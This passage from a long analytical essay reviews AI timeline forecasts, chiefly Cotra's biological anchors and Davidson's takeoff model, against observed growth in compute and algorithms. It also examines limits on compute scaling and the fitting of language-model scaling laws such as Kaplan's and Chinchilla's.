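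Horizon length, by contrast, suggests a wide gap. Training with feedback after a few seconds may be enough for 20% of tasks, while the rest may require feedback after weeks or months. A month is a little over five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds, so the gap in training compute would be more than five orders of magnitude. This estimate depends entirely on Cotra's untested idea that long tasks need long training episodes.

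The range runs from one to eight orders of magnitude because these arguments rest on incompatible assumptions about ability. If ability is a single scale, a modest improvement takes AI from the least demanding jobs to the most demanding. If AI's strengths are very uneven, it may automate many jobs long before it can do the last few. Davidson chooses four because a gap below two seems inconsistent with how AI has improved with scale, and one well above five seems inconsistent with the data on brains. In the simple calculation without automation, a gap of one order of magnitude takes less than two years to cross, and a gap of eight takes about 17.

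### Data and other omissions

The model has no separate input for data or for training environments, the simulated or real settings in which an AI can practise a task. Davidson lists this among its main limitations. He says takeoff could be slower than predicted if good data takes a long time to produce, or faster if it doesn't. He suggests that a fuller model might have a combined gap that developers could cross with more compute or better data. Some of his reasoning would carry over, since investment and automation could increase the supply of data too. But compute was already growing exponentially, and he notes that the amount of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years.

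This omission matters for the sufficiency assumption. If AI can't manage a hospital ward because nobody has recorded how people do it, cheaper chips won't provide the missing recordings. But a model that measures all progress in effective compute would still show AI moving steadily towards full automation.

The model also assumes that abilities improve smoothly, that organisations deploy AI without delay and that workers move immediately to tasks AI can't do. Davidson uses his judgement to adjust for these limitations. He gives sudden jumps more weight than the simulations do, which raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, and otherwise expects takeoff to last about 30% longer. His median remains three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

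### Counterintuitive results

Some of the model's behaviour depends on how its code spreads tasks along the compute scale. The user chooses the compute required to automate 100% of tasks and the size of the gap, and the code calculates the rest. It divides the gap into seven steps of equal size in orders of magnitude, then places 10% automation 8.5 steps below full automation and 5% automation 9.5 steps below.

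With the best-guess inputs, AI can do 5% of tasks at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. Suppose someone learns that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than they thought, but learns nothing new about the easier ones. They would raise the requirement for all tasks to 10³⁹ and widen the gap to seven orders of magnitude, which keeps the 20% point at 10³². But the wider gap also spreads out the requirements below 20%, so the 5% point drops to 10²⁹·⁵. Raising the estimate for the hardest tasks therefore makes the easy tasks require about twelve times less compute, and the surge in investment comes roughly two and a half years earlier.

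If tasks are widely spread above 20%, that is some reason to think they are widely spread below it too, but that empirical claim needs its own evidence. Changing the code so that the early requirements depend only on the 20% point removes the effect and makes takeoff in this example last about 11 years instead of 8.6.

A similar objection applies to one of the model's main conclusions, that for a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap brings AGI sooner. In the model, this happens because a wider gap means useful AI needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. In reality, whatever widens the gap might also make AI less useful to researchers. For example, if companies struggle to fit AI into their work, AI laboratories may struggle too. The same model predicts a later AGI when the gap is widened to seven orders of magnitude, research bottlenecks are made more severe,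 and the option of trading training for thinking time is removed.

Davidson's model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty others. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander worries that forecasters who get a surprising date from a model with so many adjustable inputs may revise them until the answer matches what people around them already believe. He is less worried about the estimate of a three-year takeoff, because there was no prevailing view for it to match. He also found that most changes to the inputs moved the date but kept the late acceleration, although the model's "conservative" settings removed it.

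### What later models keep

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the structure and puts it inside a more detailed model of the economy. It takes its central requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP from Cotra. It assumes that AI can already do 10% of tasks, and that this share stays fixed until effective compute reaches the bottom of the gap. The share then rises linearly with each order of magnitude until it reaches 100%. The default gap is about six orders of magnitude, so each one automates another 15% of tasks. The paper cites only "weak evidence" for the gap's size, and users can change it.

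*GATE* applies Cotra's estimate more broadly than Davidson did, to all tasks in the economy, manual as well as mental. The paper acknowledges this simplification. It also says that effective compute is a poor measure of breakthroughs that create new abilities, and that leaving out data could make its forecast dates too early.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of a draft, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to a different part of *GATE*. He thinks its assumptions amount to ignoring the possibility that AI will become much faster or better than people at research. That would make *GATE*'s predictions too conservative about what happens as AI approaches full automation, but his objection doesn't affect whether 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP would be enough to get there.

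AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps effective compute but drops the comparison with the brain. It estimates how much is needed from *time horizons*, a measure developed by METR, which tests AI systems' abilities. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters extend the trend in coding tasks to a level at which they think AI could replace all of an AI company's programmers. They then estimate how quickly AI would acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and account for the compute that experiments use.

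This bases the requirement on the performance of real AI systems, which is clearly better than using synapse counts. But extending the trend still relies on the sufficiency assumption. The forecasters prefer a curve on which time horizons become infinite at a finite level of effective compute, because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length. That may well be true of AI in general without being true of present methods at any scale. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, switching to an ordinary exponential trend delays the automation of coding by five years, to 2034. He is also unsure what time horizon would be long enough, and asks whether it might be a month or a hundred years.

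The model still has no separate input for data. It implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 partly because data might slow progress. Kokotajlo thinks present methods may also be unable to learn efficiently from small amounts of data or to keep learning after training. He suspects that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate most AI research anyway, and that the missing methods would follow soon afterwards. His view is closer to the research-input reading than anything in Davidson's model, because it requires only enough compute to produce AI that can discover better methods, rather than enough to reach AGI with existing ones.

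METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) greatly simplifies the AI Futures Model and finds that its conclusions mostly hold. How to measure algorithmic progress remains very uncertain, as does how much real work AI can automate at a given level of effective compute. Davidson tried to estimate the latter with the effective FLOP gap.

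## How have the two forecasts fared since they were made?

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which at her assumed prices would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest publicly known run that year trained xAI's language model Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Her forecast was very good for a quantity that had to grow several thousandfold in five years, although it helped that two errors cancelled out. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $490 million, so xAI spent about half as much as Cotra expected and got about two and a half times as much computation per dollar.

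Her forecast did much worse on algorithms, and on how fast spending would grow from 2025 onwards.

### Inputs, predicted and observed

The table gives each input as a yearly multiple, so 2 means doubling every year. Most of the observed figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November. The figure for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's study of how long training runs last.

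| Input | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, before investors "wake up" | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | slightly above 1 | 1.5 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 | about 1.2 | 3 (range 2–6) |
| Effective compute | about 7 | about 2.5 | 2.5 | about 15 |

Up to 2025, nearly all of Cotra's error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), blames her choice of evidence, the AlexNet study, which measured progress towards an easy target on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Even in that study, algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year, faster than she assumed. After 2025, her spending assumption is just as far off, because she expected spending growth to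 slow to 1.4 times a year once training runs cost a billion dollars.

Alexander also repeats a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for price trends and algorithmic progress. The model therefore understated the uncertainty, and it put the chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical forecast at less than 10%.

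Published comparisons differ on how far the forecasts underestimated growth in effective compute. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. A 2025 update of Davidson's model, which Alexander draws on, puts expected growth at 2.5-fold and observed growth at about 12-fold. The observed figures differ because Alexander multiplies separate estimates of spending, prices and training time to get 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, while the update uses the measured growth in training compute, which was then four- to fivefold. Both multiply by three to account for better algorithms. The expected figures are harder to reconcile. Davidson's original settings give 2.5, but 3.6 doesn't match Cotra's forecast for either of her periods. It may be a mistake, since it is the same as Alexander's figure for observed growth in physical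 compute.

Neither forecast includes training time. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in the models' training compute since 2018. Longer runs cost more, so the 3.5-fold growth in spending already includes their effect.

The price of compute has fallen unevenly. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), but by only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024. Cotra's forecast of 32% a year therefore looked too optimistic in mid-2024 but slightly pessimistic by the end of 2025, after buyers had switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

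The record on spending is less clear than the table suggests. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. At that rate, the cost has only about doubled each year. Either growth has slowed, or companies now disclose too little for outsiders to identify the biggest runs.

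Final training runs are also a small part of what the companies spend. GPT-4.5's final run cost perhaps $400 million, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI counts final runs separately from the experiments that precede them. Cotra had guessed that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final run.

### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

The update moves Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. It makes two changes, and running the model with each of them alone shows how much each contributes:

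| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Depending on which change is applied first, the measured inputs bring the date forward by three to five years and the lower requirement by six to eight. The update attributes about half of the shift to the measurements, which somewhat overstates their effect. The headline date of 2030 is an average of three scenarios that assume different rates of progress.

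The lower requirement starts from a guess that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks. The author estimates that those systems had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's forecast, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Full automation should therefore need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, five thousand times less than his original estimate of 10³⁶.

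The author admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. Its main support is a set of METR tests in which late-2024 models did about as well on research engineering problems as people who had worked for four hours. But the exact percentage makes little difference, since a guess of 1% gives 5 × 10³² FLOP. The width of the gap matters far more. With the same 1% guess and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, as in the update's conservative scenario, the requirement rises to 10³⁵ FLOP. Nobody has measured this gap, which the update uses in place of another unmeasured quantity.

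Some of the update's predictions can now be checked. Its central scenario had leading AI companies' revenue growing three- to tenfold in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion that year, and that OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the twelve months to August 2026. The update also predicted a 2025 system trained on about ten times GPT-4's compute, and Grok 4 used about 17 times as much. However, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT model being roughly a hundred times larger than the last.

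In the central scenario for 2026, society wakes up to AGI, investment surges, and AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks. Investment has surged. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. If anything, the update was too cautious about investment. It predicted that the systems of 2027 would come from data centres costing about $10 billion, but a one-gigawatt site now costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The share of research tasks that AI can do matters most for the forecast, but there is no agreed measurement of it.

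The aggressive scenario has clearly failed. In it, AI would beat researchers on, or nearly max out, almost every cognitive benchmark from 2024 or earlier by about the end of 2025. That included solving most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score at that point was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. AI would also do all economic tasks by the end of 2026 in this scenario. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch sets for employees when tested on tasks from its own work.

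### What the tournament forecasters expected

Cotra's inputs can also be compared with other people's predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, answered questions about threats to humanity. Some questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses the superforecasters' median answers as inputs to Cotra's model.

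| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $490 million in 2025 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |

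With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Many of them started from what they thought recent training runs had cost, about $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. They pointed out that technology companies were cutting costs and that language models might run short of data, and some suspected that companies were spending for status. Cotra had started from how much a company could raise if it believed transformative AI was within reach, and arrived at $100 billion for a single run in 2040.

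Cotra's method did better. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest run in 2050 will cost about $300 million, and Grok 4 exceeded that cost 25 years early. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms, although their question covered only image recognition, where she expected faster progress than on transformative AI. The price comparison is also imprecise, because the tournament asked about retail prices and large companies pay less.

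Their other short-term AI forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, looked at four milestones that AI systems had since reached, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts in the field 24.6%. Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did best shared no particular view about long-term risks.

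These inputs explain only part of the superforecasters' low probability for transformative AI. With them, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%, using a definition that requires world output to grow by more than 15% in a year. Most of their disagreement with Cotra must therefore have been about something else, such as how much compute is enough or whether AI would affect growth so strongly, and their mistakes about spending don't settle either question.

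### What the inputs say about the requirement

Rapid growth in compute is good evidence for attainability, the claim that somebody can afford a given amount, but much weaker evidence for sufficiency. The observed columns in the tables above would look the same if transformative AI needed 10⁴⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, or if those methods could never produce it.

The data are enough to test the lowest of Cotra's estimates, the lifetime anchor, which has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and to over 10²⁸ even at the low end of Epoch's range. AI has therefore passed this median without making the economy double every two and a half years. Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight, so the result is weak evidence against her forecast. Her short-horizon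 anchor, with a median of 10³¹ FLOP, is a more serious test. On current trends, the largest training run would reach that median in 2027, or in late 2028 if algorithmic gains stop at the hundredfold limit she set for that anchor.

Alexander is more impressed by the overall record. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that correcting two inputs, compute growth and algorithmic progress, gives a forecast that would have looked prescient. He notes that Davidson's model then gives AGI in 2030, "which matches the current vibes". But correcting only the growth rates gives late 2034. The rest of the move to 2030 comes from the guess about AI research tasks and the unmeasured gap.

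The match with current opinion would be weak support for the forecast in any case. The people who hold those opinions have seen the same trends the forecasts are based on, and many have read the forecasts themselves, so opinion and forecast can easily agree and both be wrong. Confirming the forecast would require AI to reach some predicted level of ability at the predicted amount of compute.

Alexander does offer one argument about the requirement itself, based on METR's tests, which show that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. Since these systems are not AGI, he thinks this rules out Cotra's "seconds" anchor. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces.

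This confuses two quantities. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon length is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. A model can learn from feedback that arrives after every word and still complete a task that takes a person an hour. If today's systems acquired their abilities that way, METR's results support short training horizons and contradict Alexander's conclusion. The evidence is ambiguous because developers now also train models on long problems and reward them only at the end. But the length of tasks that finished systems can complete cannot rule out the short-horizon anchor, and training runs have not yet reached that anchor's median compute estimate.

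He adds that the choice of anchor hardly matters when AI has to cross twelve orders of magnitude. But the short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that distance. At the recent growth rate of fifteenfold a year, compute would grow by seven orders of magnitude in about six years, compared with 27 under Cotra's original assumptions. So the compute requirement affects the forecast date less than it used to, but only as long as compute keeps growing this fast.

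### Can compute keep growing?

The leading companies' computing power has so far grown faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and because chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably account for less than half of that stock, so they can still take a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% between them and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

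After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Davidson's model assumes roughly that, but continued scaling then depends on the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Progress would continue even without faster economic growth, because constant spending would still add new and better chips every year.

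Chip production is already growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the 2025 shortage was in memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Demand has grown so quickly that hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, even though new chips offer more performance for the money.

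A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites that will open in 2028 are largely known. The largest today, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean that the largest site's computing power grows a little over twofold a year. Developers can use more computing power than one site provides by spreading a training run over several. The 2025 update puts the limit on a single run at about 10²⁹ FLOP for electricity, about 10³⁰ for chip production and for data, and about 10³¹ for communication delays inside data centres. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs would reach the electricity limit in late 2028 and the communication limit in 2031.

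Longer training runs will soon stop helping. A run that lasts too long is outperformed by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms, and Epoch AI calculates that the best length is at most about nine months. Leading developers would reach that length around May 2027, though it could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers use more chips to make up the difference.

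Money is the hardest limit to judge. Five of the largest builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on track to spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth increasingly depends on outside finance. In August, Epoch AI judged from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

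A fall in AI share prices could change that. It would make raising money more expensive, though it wouldn't affect chips that companies have already installed or data centres they have already paid for. Data centres take a long time to build, so any cut in investment would mostly affect training runs from 2028 onwards.

Even without a crash, spending is approaching the ceiling in Cotra's model. That ceiling is 1% of the largest economy's output, now about $300 billion, and her model has spending reaching it in the early 2040s. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's cost, it would get there around 2030. A training run at her medium-horizon median would still be too expensive then, even after the thousandfold algorithmic gain she allows for it. After that, compute could grow only through cheaper chips and a larger economy. At today's rate of price improvement, the run would become affordable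 in about 2037, seven years earlier than on her original inputs.

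## How firm are the scaling laws for language models?

Bigger training runs are only worth paying for if they keep lowering the model's error. The best-known formula for how a language model's error falls comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other five letters are fitted constants.

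E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since a network of limited size can't represent the perfect predictor however long it trains. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

### Splitting a compute budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP. For each token, every parameter needs about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. With a fixed compute budget C, doubling the size of the model therefore halves the amount of text it can train on.

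To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The left side measures how much the loss falls when the model grows by a small percentage. The right side measures how much it rises when the data shrinks by the same percentage. If the two differ, the developer can lower the loss by shifting compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives:

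N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the model and the data should both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold budget calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Putting these values back into the formula leaves a law in compute alone:

L = E + k × C^(−ab/(a+b))

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls the compute scaling law a ratio law because it relates changes in loss to changes in compute, without tying any amount of compute to a level of ability.

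Before rounding, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. The table starts from the compute used to train Chinchilla, the language model they built to test their results.

| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Best amount of text | Loss above E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 40 billion parameters | 2.4 trillion tokens | 0.225 | 1.918 |
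| Ten times more | 115 billion | 8.3 trillion | 0.158 | 1.851 |
| A hundred times more | 330 billion | 29 trillion | 0.110 | 1.804 |

Each tenfold increase removes 30% of the loss above E, but the total loss falls by only 3.5% the first time and 2.6% the second. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 14.7% to 15.7% and then to 16.5%. With this value of E, it cannot exceed 18.4%.

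### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had reached a different conclusion about how to split compute between model size and data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%. They concluded that, as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

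Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. They recorded the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula above. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

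Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but split it differently between model size and training data, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test. Since compute was equal, the improvement came almost entirely from a better method.

The two exponents imply increasingly different model sizes as compute grows. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times larger, while 0.50 implies one 32 times larger.

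### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one choice at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

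| Training setup | Exponent for model size | Fit to a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute in the network's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.997 |

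Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models spent much of their budget on it, which made them look as if they needed more text than they did. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed turned out to matter little. (Kaplan's own exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the number of tokens processed in each step, reduced it to 0.73.)

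*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a big part of a small model but a negligible part of a large one. When Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Chinchilla's formula, using Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

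The two explanations give different weight to counting and to training settings, but both support an exponent near 0.5 and trace the error to small models. The R² values in the last column of Porian's table are more worrying for forecasters, because they show that a line can fit small experiments very closely and still have the wrong slope. An R² of 1 means that every point lies exactly on the line, and the incorrect exponent of 0.835 fitted its data slightly better than the corrected one did.

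### How much depends on the fit

Chinchilla's formula contained a mistake too. Two of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods supported the 20 tokens per parameter that they used for Chinchilla, but the fitted formula implied about 70. To investigate, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 training results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again.

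The original fitting program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants, as one of the lead researchers on Chinchilla later confirmed. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made things worse by raising the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

The reported uncertainty was also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a more exact reading of the chart and found an exponent of about 0.50, with a range more than forty times wider.

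Using the corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658) makes a large difference to extrapolation:

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best split at Chinchilla's compute | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Loss at Chinchilla's compute | 1.918 | 1.974 |
| Loss with a hundred times more | 1.804 | 1.886 |
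| Compute needed for a loss of 1.85, relative to Chinchilla's | 10 | 6,600 |

The corrected split is almost exactly what Chinchilla used, so the practical advice still holds, but the long-range prediction changes. With the original constants, a hundred times more compute brings the loss to 1.804. With the corrected ones, no amount of compute would bring it that low, because E is 1.817. This limit is itself uncertain, since the corrected E has a standard error of 0.03. Two fits to essentially the same experiments can therefore give different answers about whether a given loss is possible at all, which is the kind of question that the sufficiency assumption raises.

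Even sound fits to the same data can give different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training results, including the data recovered from Chinchilla's chart. They fitted each set with the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the results at least as well. When they extrapolated these alternatives to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

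The standard procedure often misses the best fit, so a more thorough search would reduce some of that spread. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75, because the curve is so flat at large scale that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute.

An error of 14- to 146-fold would shift a forecast by one to two years if effective compute keeps growing fifteenfold a year, and by three to five years at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Cotra assumed after 2025. That is uncomfortable but tolerable compared with the uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI needs.

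The choice of formula matters too. Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for size and data, whereas Kaplan's combines them so that each affects how much the other helps. *Skaling* (2026) tests a hybrid of the two. The hybrid was only slightly better than Hoffmann's formula at predicting the most distant runs when both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, but it cut the error about sixfold when they were fitted to an L-shaped subset of those runs. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting* that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

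### What has anyone observed at the largest scales?

Kaplan and colleagues reported that their laws held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla succeeded with about 190 times the largest of these budgets, which is real evidence that their results extrapolate. However, it supports the split between model size and data much more than the shape of the curve, because the researchers had only two comparable large runs and none at intermediate budgets.

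They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets than a power law implies, though they didn't include this in the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data because the slope can differ between ranges.

Grok 4's training run was nearly 900 times larger than Chinchilla's and about 170,000 times larger than the biggest of those nine budgets. Bengio and colleagues report that using more compute for initial training still improves models' capabilities, although a growing share of progress comes from techniques applied afterwards. This doesn't show whether the loss has stayed on the predicted curve, and outsiders can't easily check because companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models. The debate over OpenAI's GPT-4.5 doesn't settle this either, because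 it was about the model's abilities rather than its loss.

Developers of commercial models also deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

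This makes it harder to apply the published fits. If every experiment uses the same ratio of text to parameters, the size and data terms shrink together and their effects are hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) measures how well such fits predict the loss at other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained half.

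### Why do power laws appear, and where would they end?

One theory derives the power law from the structure of the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, suppose that real data vary in only d independent ways, even though each example contains far more numbers. A network divides this d-dimensional space into small regions and approximates the correct answer within each one. Halving the width of the regions requires 2ᵈ times as many regions, and therefore about 2ᵈ times as many parameters (N). If the error shrinks with the fourth power of the width, loss falls as N^(−4/d).

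This explains why progress is so slow in domains with many dimensions. Image classifiers have shown exponents of about 0.5, which implies about eight dimensions, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for language implies about 53. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relationship in artificial problems where they could control the number of dimensions. For language models, their measurements of that number were so uncertain that they could give only a lower bound.

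The test for language also depends on the formula fitted to the data. Kaplan's law has no constant like E, and when one is added, the loss above that constant falls much faster. With the exponent of about 0.34 from Chinchilla's formula, the same theory implies roughly 12 dimensions instead of 53.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* starts from the network instead. A language model has to represent many more features (roughly, concepts and patterns) than the number of values it carries for each token, which is called its width. The features therefore overlap, and the interference between them adds an error proportional to 1/width. Liu argues that extra layers help mainly by averaging out errors. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows with the cube of the width, so the error is proportional to N^(−1/3). This exponent is very close to the one in Chinchilla's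 formula.

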